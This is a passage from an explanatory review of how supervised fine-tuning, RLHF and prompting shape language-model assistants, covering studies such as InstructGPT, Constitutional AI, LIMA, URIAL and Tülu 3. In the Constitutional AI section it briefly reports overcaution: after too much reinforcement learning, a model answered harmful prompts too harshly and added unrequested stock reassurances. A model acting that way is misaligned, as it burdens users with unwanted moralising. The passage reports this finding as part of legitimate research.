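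Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But the results don't show that training on preferences works better than training on demonstrations for the same effort. The later stages added rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, while the SFT-only model received no comparable quantity of extra demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also took about 12 times as much computing as SFT (1.6% of the amount used for pretraining, compared with 0.13%).

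FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained models on about a million examples from each, but labelers clearly preferred the model trained on 12,725 demonstrations. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the tasks in these collections and customers' requests. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The result supports the advice in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* that the best training prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

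During RLHF, the model's scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Strengthening the KL penalty never fully restored the scores, and using GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the SFT-only model gave similar results. Mixing in updates on pretraining text worked better and reduced the declines on every test.

The SFT-only model did best on one safety measure, producing the least toxic text when asked to continue sentences from a toxicity test. But labelers liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the text may have been very short or degenerate.

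### Constitutional AI's supervised phase

Anthropic soon stopped using people to write the demonstrations that teach a model to handle harmful requests, and had a model write them instead. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, using RLHF. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful text, and it often complied. They then asked it to criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. In their example, the model agrees to help someone get into a neighbor's wifi, then identifies this as an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They repeated this cycle four times per prompt, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time.

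They then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and the rewritten answers, without the criticisms. This set contained about 731,000 rewritten answers to 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest. To keep the model useful, the researchers added about 271,000 of the helpful model's answers to ordinary human-written prompts. People wrote none of these roughly one million answers, but the model that wrote them had learned from people's preferences.

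Bai and colleagues say they put this phase first because it shifts the kind of answer the model gives, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and less training. Without this phase, an answer of the desired kind could be as hard to find as the one-in-a-million answer in the earlier example.

That reason is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. Constitutional AI's reinforcement learning runs started from the SFT-only model, while the RLHF runs used for comparison started directly from a base model. Crowdworkers still found the assistants from those RLHF runs more helpful than the SFT-only model, so a separate supervised phase isn't essential. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier preparatory step, context distillation (training a model to behave as if a certain text came before every prompt), because it added little compared with reinforcement learning.

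The effect of each stage on behavior is better documented. Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better response at each turn. They judged the SFT-only model more helpful and more harmless than the base model. It was also more harmless than the RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, using a model's judgments of harmlessness in place of people's. The resulting models were significantly more harmless than the SFT-only model and both RLHF models.

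In the supervised procedure, large models did almost as well when they rewrote answers without criticizing them first, and adding principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores. Extra rounds of revision raised those scores but made the answers somewhat less helpful. The scores come from a preference model rather than from people, and the researchers warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end.

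Too much reinforcement learning also made the model answer harmful prompts too harshly or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### The case of text-davinci-002

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF can be hard to tell apart in a finished model. In 2022, many users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 assumed that it was an RLHF model like the InstructGPT models announced that January. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identified RLHF as the cause of the model's tendency to return to the same few answers.

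OpenAI's model index for researchers later described the training method differently, as "FeedME", which meant supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. According to the index, the model OpenAI had trained with PPO against a reward model was the next one, text-davinci-003. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the original author corrected the mistake and regretted treating an attractive hypothesis as an established fact.

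Users disagreed about who was to blame. In the discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant thought the documentation was easy to misread and that OpenAI had done little to clear it up. Another replied that practically everyone had misread it, and that OpenAI was accused of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months.

FeedME also does more than imitate people, because labelers' ratings decide which model outputs become demonstrations. Their preferences therefore influence the result even though the training uses the SFT loss. Keeping only the outputs rated 7 amounts to giving rewards of 1 and 0 to samples from an earlier model. If that earlier model had been through RLHF, SFT could also have copied its habits. A narrow range of answers is therefore poor evidence of which method a developer used. Researchers who treated text-davinci-002 as an RLHF model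 also mislabeled the training stage they were measuring.

### From human to model demonstrators

Meta used a similar method and called it RLHF. *Llama 2* (2023) describes "rejection sampling", in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and is fine-tuned on the one that a reward model scores highest. Meta's early RLHF versions used only this method, and later ones added PPO. Meta generated the answers with its largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected ones, so the smaller models acquired some of the effects of preference training by imitation.

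Before those rounds, Meta used human demonstrations. It began with public instruction data, then replaced millions of those examples with a smaller set from its own contractors. Meta says results "notably improved" but gives no figures. It stopped after collecting 27,540 examples.

To check the quality of the human demonstrations, Meta's researchers compared 180 of them with the SFT model's outputs and found the outputs often competitive. Meta therefore moved more of its annotators' effort to comparing answers, and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. A manual check of 180 examples is weak evidence for such a large shift, but it fits the Reddit results, where the supervised model came close to its demonstrators. Additional demonstrations add little once a model writes about as well as the people who wrote them.

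Meta trained the image-understanding version of Llama 3 on a small final dataset in which people or Meta's best models had rewritten and verified every answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this training significantly improved human ratings without lowering benchmark results.

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 project relied much more on models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists 939,344 SFT prompts by source. Two collections of conversations created by paid experts and volunteers supplied 16,632 of them, less than 2%. Another 100,000 came from real users' conversations with GPT-4, and about 90,000 came from FLAN.

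Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to write mathematics and programming problems. To keep the problems varied, they gave it short descriptions of imaginary people, drawn from a set of about 250,000, and asked for a problem suited to each. GPT-4o also wrote the step-by-step mathematics solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. They note that model-written data is cheaper than human writing and easier to adapt to a particular skill.

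### Scores after each stage

Tülu 3 also provides one of the clearest records of what the later stages add. The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. The columns are for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and higher scores are better.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |
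| Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Obeying stated constraints (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
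| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

DPO changed scores most on chat answers, which another language model judges against a reference model's answers, with a correction for length. It nearly tripled the 8-billion-parameter model's chat score and added about 20 points at the larger sizes. Scores for recall of facts hardly moved or fell slightly. These results are consistent with preference training mostly changing how a model answers, but the mathematics scores fit that explanation less well. DPO raised them by about 10 points in the two smaller models and lowered them in the largest, where reinforcement learning then added more than 7 points.

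At every size, the SFT-only model has the highest safety score. About 111,000 of its training prompts, or 12%, taught it to refuse unsafe requests and to handle other unsuitable ones. The later stages made the models better assistants on average but somewhat less safe by this measure. The 8-billion-parameter model's final safety score was still about 10 points above that of Meta's own chat model of the same size.

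These scores start with the SFT-only model, so they don't show what SFT added to the base model. Each stage also introduced both new data and a new method, and the table can't separate their effects. The researchers used these same tests to choose their data and settings, so the gains may be larger than they would be on tasks nobody had tuned for. They held out a second group of tests to check for this, but it included no safety tests.

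Olmo 3 followed a year later. Ettinger and colleagues report that each training stage improved its "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The demonstrations for these models include long, model-written chains of reasoning. The researchers say that training on preference pairs then improves the model beyond what SFT alone can achieve and prepares it for reinforcement learning. They report further improvement from extending the reinforcement learning run for a version called Olmo 3.1.

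The final 32-billion-parameter model scores 96.2 on MATH, compared with 49.2 for the OLMo 2 chat model of the same size. On PopQA it scores 30.9, compared with 37.2 for the OLMo 2 model. Pretraining and post-training both changed between the two generations, so neither difference can be attributed to one stage alone.

Post-training has also become a larger part of the work. For the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days of training, including repeated runs of each stage with different settings. That share is much larger than InstructGPT's, although it measures time rather than computation.

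### Practice in 2026

The textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes how SFT datasets have grown. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 human-written examples could produce leading results. Large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. About a million prompts are enough for a good start to post-training, and returns diminish quickly beyond that. The chapter adds that later stages can repair some of the noise in SFT data, so developers should optimize the whole sequence rather than perfect one stage. This is practical advice, not the result of a controlled test.

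People still write some of the prompts used in SFT. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT set that combines public instruction data with custom material, which includes both human-written prompts and synthetic instructions from stronger teacher models. Arcee had reserved most of its computing time for pretraining, so it followed SFT with only a short run of reinforcement learning. It describes the released model as a preview rather than a fully post-trained model. Such a release may be close to an SFT-only model.

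Some recipes use no human comparisons after SFT. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two SFT models, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Each then goes through its own reinforcement learning run, in which programs check the answers. The developers chose only prompts with checkable answers because errors in a reward model could have overwhelmed the useful training signal. SFT has a larger role in alignment here than it had in InstructGPT, because a checking program can't reward a suitable tone or a well-judged refusal. Those have to come mainly from the demonstrations or from pretraining.

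Developers also no longer use SFT only at the start. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3, like DeepSeek-R1, went through repeated rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained a version, R1-Zero, that skipped the initial SFT. Jiang and colleagues see the same trend in application papers from 2023 to 2025, which increasingly combine SFT with reinforcement learning and rely on model-generated text.

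When training still uses human preferences, it may use them indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but collects no new human judgments for it. The developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of people's choices between answers, but left out the choices. They used an existing open reward model to score the new model's answers. Its scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints, so the developers found prompts about following detailed instructions unsuitable for this stage.

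## Experiments with few examples or none

Several research groups have studied how many examples a base model needs to become an assistant by starting with no further training or a small set of examples. A developer who fine-tunes on a million prompts doesn't learn how many of them were needed.

### A prompt in place of training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first tried the method that took the least work. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text in front of each request to a base model. They wrote it quickly, before they built any tests, and none of the conversations shows the assistant turning down a harmful request.

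The team tried the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their main test checked whether each model favored the better answer in about 200 pairs. The prompt improved the scores, and performance rose with model size even on the harmlessness pairs, which the conversations in the prompt didn't cover. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity tended to fall with model size when the prompt was included. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, while the two largest wrote better code. A large base model can apparently infer from a few conversations what kind of character is speaking and extend that character to new situations.

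A long prompt uses up computation and space in the model's context window, so the team looked for a way to build it into the weights. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would not have the same effect, as a toy example shows. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list expects to see such lists, but it doesn't begin its next text with 64. The team's alternative was context distillation, with the loss

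$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $X$ text from a large corpus. The new model never sees the prompt. At each token, it learns to match the probabilities that the original model gives when the prompt is there. In practice, the prompted 52-billion-parameter model supplied the targets for every size. The researchers stored only its 50 most probable tokens at each position and grouped the others into one category. Half the text was ordinary pretraining data, and half was questions from the website Stack Exchange, with answers labeled as the assistant's.

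Contractors then compared the models in conversation. The distilled versions won 46% of comparisons with prompted models of the same size. Models with only one example conversation in the prompt won 44% at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion, so the other 13 conversations added little that the contractors noticed. But the contractors preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time, which Askell and colleagues attribute to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. The comparison included no unprompted base model because one would rarely have kept to the dialogue format.

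Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model might sound like an honest expert but misrepresent its own abilities, for instance by implying that it can book a flight. Anthropic soon moved to RLHF and dropped context distillation from its training process.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They were testing what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

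The researchers carefully chose 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to website wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. They paired highly rated Stack Exchange questions with their top answers, keeping only answers that scored at least 10 and were not short, very long or in the first person. Because readers' votes helped select the demonstrations, the data reflected human preferences even though the training method did not use them.

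Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or equally good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of cases. LIMA also beat the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 demonstrations in the Alpaca dataset. Only this comparison used a shared base model, and neither model had preference training. The other four assistants also differed from LIMA in their pretraining, so the results don't measure what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

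Smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA supported the emphasis on selecting examples. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, and the varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no difference to the grade.

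LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers held conversations with it. They then added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the data and trained again from the base model. The new version failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so the base model had probably learned this from its pretraining text, and the dialogues taught it when to use the skill.

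LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data included 13 harmful or offensive requests with answers that partly or fully declined them. LIMA gave safe answers to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues also say that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants and that writing its training examples takes much mental effort.

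In the training reports above, SFT sets grew far beyond 1,000 examples, to around a million prompts, most of them with answers from other models. The idea that a small set can be enough remained influential in research, and projects such as LIMO and s1 (both 2025) applied it to reasoning.

### Comparing models token by token

LIMA's success is indirect evidence, because a small dataset could in principle change a model a great deal. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the changes directly. They had a post-trained model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token.

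The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version had the same top choice of token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 questions. The chat model's top choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. The remaining "shifted" tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "However", "Thank", "Here", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the models agreed on the breed's name and weight. Two SFT-only models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had similarly few shifted tokens, and of similar kinds. Shifted tokens were most common near the start of an answer.

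This method makes the models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model always continues text that the post-trained model has written. On its own, the base model might never have started such an answer. Even with agreement at 77.7% of positions, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 45 places in a 200-token answer, and any of these could have changed the direction of the text. The method also counts every token equally, so a difference on "Thank" matters as much as one on a digit in a calculation.

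If style is most of the difference, a prompt should be able to supply it. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) had already tried this with base Llama 2. For each request, it retrieved similar prompts from a pool of 9,716, each with an answer by GPT-3.5, and placed these prompts and answers before the request as examples. Lin and colleagues instead used a fixed prompt, URIAL, with a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in total. The sample answers open by engaging with the question, often continue with a numbered list and end with a summary. One answers a request for help hurting someone by explaining the ethical problem and suggesting better ways to handle the situation.

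GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the last column averages all six qualities:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
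| Llama 2 7B base, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (SFT) | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

On average, URIAL scored higher than the developers' own post-training for the two stronger base models, and it also did better in a human evaluation of paired answers. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 4.62 with only one example. The large difference between URIAL and plain examples comes from the system description and the restyled answers.

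But URIAL's prompt drew on preference training. Lin and colleagues modeled its answers on the habits of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adapted its description of the assistant from Llama 2's chat version. RLHF had helped to identify the style people like, and URIAL copied that style. Lin and colleagues also don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for post-training. Models using it were still weak at mathematics and programming, and the researchers say these tasks may need training.

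### Whether style had misled the judges

Both LIMA and URIAL relied on judges who read answers and said which they liked. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published in May 2023, the same month as *LIMA*, gave reason for caution about such judges. It studied open models fine-tuned on the outputs of stronger commercial ones. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and adherence to instructions, but it did little for factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals.

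This finding supports the hypothesis but weakens the crowdworker evidence for it. If imitation copies a stronger model's manner but not its abilities, those abilities probably depend on pretraining, and the paper recommends closing the gap with better base models. It also points out that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy a competitor's assistant.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead of judges. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about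 1.6. This growth must eventually slow because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it showed no plateau at the sizes LIMA used.

GPT-4o also classified the wrong answers from Llama 3 models trained on no examples, 100, 1,000 or the full set. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then leveled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. The total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, though for mathematics the difference was small ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93) and based on four models.

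Another experiment shows how far a judge can go wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task to be tested. GPT-4o then compared the answers, using LIMA's instructions to judges:

| Test | Accuracy after LIMA data | Accuracy after task data | Judge preferred LIMA-trained | Judge preferred task-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
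| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Several-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics questions, the judge almost always preferred the chattier model, although it was right less than a third as often as the other model. On multi-step questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models don't acquire their capabilities entirely in pretraining, because during post-training their reasoning "can significantly improve", or they can learn to apply it effectively. Test accuracy can't distinguish better reasoning from better use of existing reasoning. The same ambiguity affects their experiment with news that postdates the base model's training data. They report that a model post-trained on multi-step questions was better at learning and using the new facts. But before either model had received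 the news, the post-trained model answered 32 of 100 direct questions about it correctly and the base model answered 8, so post-training had evidently made the model better at using what it knew, or at guessing.

### How much a change to the output layer can do

To separate style from deeper changes, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition of superficial knowledge in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They called knowledge superficial if changing only the model's final layer could capture it. This layer turns the output of the earlier layers into a score for each possible next token, so changing it affects which tokens the model selects but not how the model combines information from the text.

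They froze the rest of the base model and trained an adjustment to the output layer, so that its next-token probabilities matched those of the chat version as closely as possible. The table gives their results for two sizes of Llama 2, with prompting and LIMA's data for comparison. Toxicity and harmful answers are better when lower:

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
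|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| 7B with LIMA data | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B, output layer only | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B with URIAL | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| 13B with LIMA data | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
| 13B, output layer only | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
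| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

On these tests, the output layer alone reproduced all of the chat models' safety, but only 53% and 62% of their gain in mathematics, and 94% and 67% of their gain in truthfulness. In one problem it got wrong, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, and the correct total is $694. The base model adds the three prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer, it works out each cost correctly but adds them up to $894. The chat model gets $694. One position where its choice differs from the base model's is the first digit of that total, where it writes 6 instead of 8. This difference would count as a single shifted token in a token count like that of Lin and colleagues.

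The method had an advantage over the two simpler ones because Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on questions from the same four benchmarks, while URIAL's prompt and LIMA's data were general. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the gap between the method and the chat model than of the method's lead over prompting.

The rows for LIMA's data also show that training a model to answer in an assistant's format does not by itself make it safe. After that training, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84% and the larger one's from 80% to 82%, presumably because the models had become better at following requests. URIAL's prompt, which explicitly describes a responsible assistant and includes one example of a careful refusal, brought the rate down to 7% or less. Models thus seem to need some instruction, though only a little, to refuse openly harmful requests.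 The test does not measure how they handle subtler ones.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

By this point, researchers were using "superficial" to refer variously to little data, shifts in style, or changes to one layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure, which is how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model to make it perform a task.

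In their definition, a task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are school mathematics problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$. A program that solves 90% of these problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand language as well as do arithmetic.

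Next, the program gets free access to the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, which don't count toward its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P)\;:\;\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it. The difference is the information the model contains about the task.

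No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any working program gives an upper bound, so the researchers built many programs and recorded each one's length and score. Some programs contained a prompt with examples, some contained training data and fine-tuned the model on it before answering, and some contained the weights of a small add-on network trained in advance. All were Python scripts, and standard software libraries did not count toward their length.

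The programs store text compressed by the model itself. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the SFT loss in different units. The earlier three-token demonstration, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, would take about 1.5 bits. The better the base model predicts a demonstration, the fewer bits the demonstration takes, so this measure is more informative than a count of examples.

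The experiments used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The main experiments used each model after the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining, which now often includes instruction data. On GSM8K, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The script without its examples takes up about 2,800 to 3,700 of those bits, depending on the method. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Obeying stated constraints (IFEval) took more information, and the models reached their best scores with programs a little over 10 million bits long, or 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, the first stage of pretraining for Olmo 3 7B used about 24 terabytes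 of text.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small sets of training data did so in the middle range, and add-on weights were best among the longest. The earlier arguments from prompting and from small datasets thus describe different parts of one curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the curve to answer the objections:

- Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance. The new definition doesn't require that, because it sets a separate complexity for each performance level. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of one small image file, and even the longest programs in the study didn't do much better. Going further may take far more information.
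- Chen and colleagues had shown that a new output layer can't reproduce a chat model's mathematics. On the new measure, this is a poor way to adapt a model. The output layer of a 7-billion-parameter model contains more than 100 million numbers, and training it alone produced programs that were both long and inaccurate. A much shorter prompt or dataset does better by influencing all the layers.

The same curves suggest that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible. The best program for a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, and the best one for the pretrained model solved 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score. For the post-trained model, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

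But post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best result rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for these tests in post-training, which could explain part of the change. The post-trained Olmo 3 model was also trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so its result doesn't show the effect of SFT alone.

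Some of the estimates of program length are probably far too high. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the whole model. If that length were necessary, the adaptation would be far from superficial. But a program can instead store the training data and repeat the fine-tuning, and the researchers' largest dataset compresses to about 30 million bits.

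### The version that survives

The original hypothesis made a claim about where a model's abilities come from and also claimed that alignment teaches only formats. The second claim is too strong. A hundred examples can fix the format of a mathematics answer, but most of the possible improvement in accuracy requires more examples, and changing only the choice of tokens recovers little more than half of what a chat model gains. A narrower claim is well supported: a prompt or a few hundred good demonstrations can give a strong base model the turn-taking, tone and layout of an assistant.

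The claim about pretraining holds in the form that Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave it, which is that a pretrained model needs very little added information to perform well on the tasks they tested. This claim is weaker than it may appear, because they set no limit on how long a "superficial" program may be. Their estimates are also upper bounds, which can show that an adaptation is small but not that it has to be large. The tasks are scored automatically, and none of them tests honesty, refusals or values.

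A short program can still be hard to find, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the program's length, not the work that produced it. For LIMA, that work included selecting and writing 1,000 examples, and for URIAL it drew on the style of assistants that had already been through preference training. Much of what a developer spends on post-training may go into this search, even if the resulting program would fit in a few kilobytes.

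## Controlled experiments on skill, generalization and diversity

Each new training stage usually brings new data as well as a new method, so it is hard to tell from a developer's published scores which of the two caused a change. Controlled experiments reduce this problem by training several models in different ways from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Most of these experiments use mathematics or games, because a program can check the answers. Far fewer use the open-ended requests that people send to an assistant.

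### Summaries and instructions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT-only and RLHF models on two open-ended tasks, summarizing and following instructions. All the main models came from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. For summarizing, the researchers fine-tuned it on the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, then trained it further with PPO and a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$. For following instructions, they took models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that had followed nearly the same steps.

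The experiments tested each model on new inputs similar to its training data and on other kinds of input. The summarizers also received news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the instruction models also received requests from a public test set and multi-step instructions whose steps often built on each other. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer. The RLHF models did better than the SFT-only models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data.

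A model can score higher than another on unfamiliar inputs even if its score drops more between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Suppose one model's win rate for summaries falls from 70% on Reddit posts to 60% on news articles, while another's falls from 50% to 45%. The first model writes better summaries of both, but its win rate falls by 10 points rather than 5. Kirk and colleagues also measured this drop, which they say gives a more nuanced picture than the scores alone.

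To test diversity, each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. Three measures compared the answers: the number of distinct sequences of up to five words, the estimated similarity in meaning, and how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other. The RLHF models gave much less varied answers to a single input than the SFT-only models did. Their answers to different inputs were also more alike on some of the measures, but by a smaller margin. The RLHF models had apparently learned habits that they applied regardless of the input.

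Users sometimes want less variety. Sixteen identical answers are fine when the question is about the capital of France, but a user asking for story ideas wants them to differ. The diversity measures don't distinguish these cases, and they also count varied mistakes as variety. The ideal result of RLHF need not be less varied than its starting point. In the earlier example with three possible answers, a penalty of $\beta=1$ spread the probability more evenly than in the SFT-only model.

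In the instruction experiment, AlpacaFarm's demonstrations and the reference answers on the instruction tests all came from text-davinci-003, a preference-trained model. The comparison therefore measures what preference training adds to a model that has already copied some of its effects. The summarizing experiment avoids this problem because people wrote its demonstrations.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can itself change how varied a model's outputs are. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures a series of models after each training stage. It separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

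### A card game and a walk through the city

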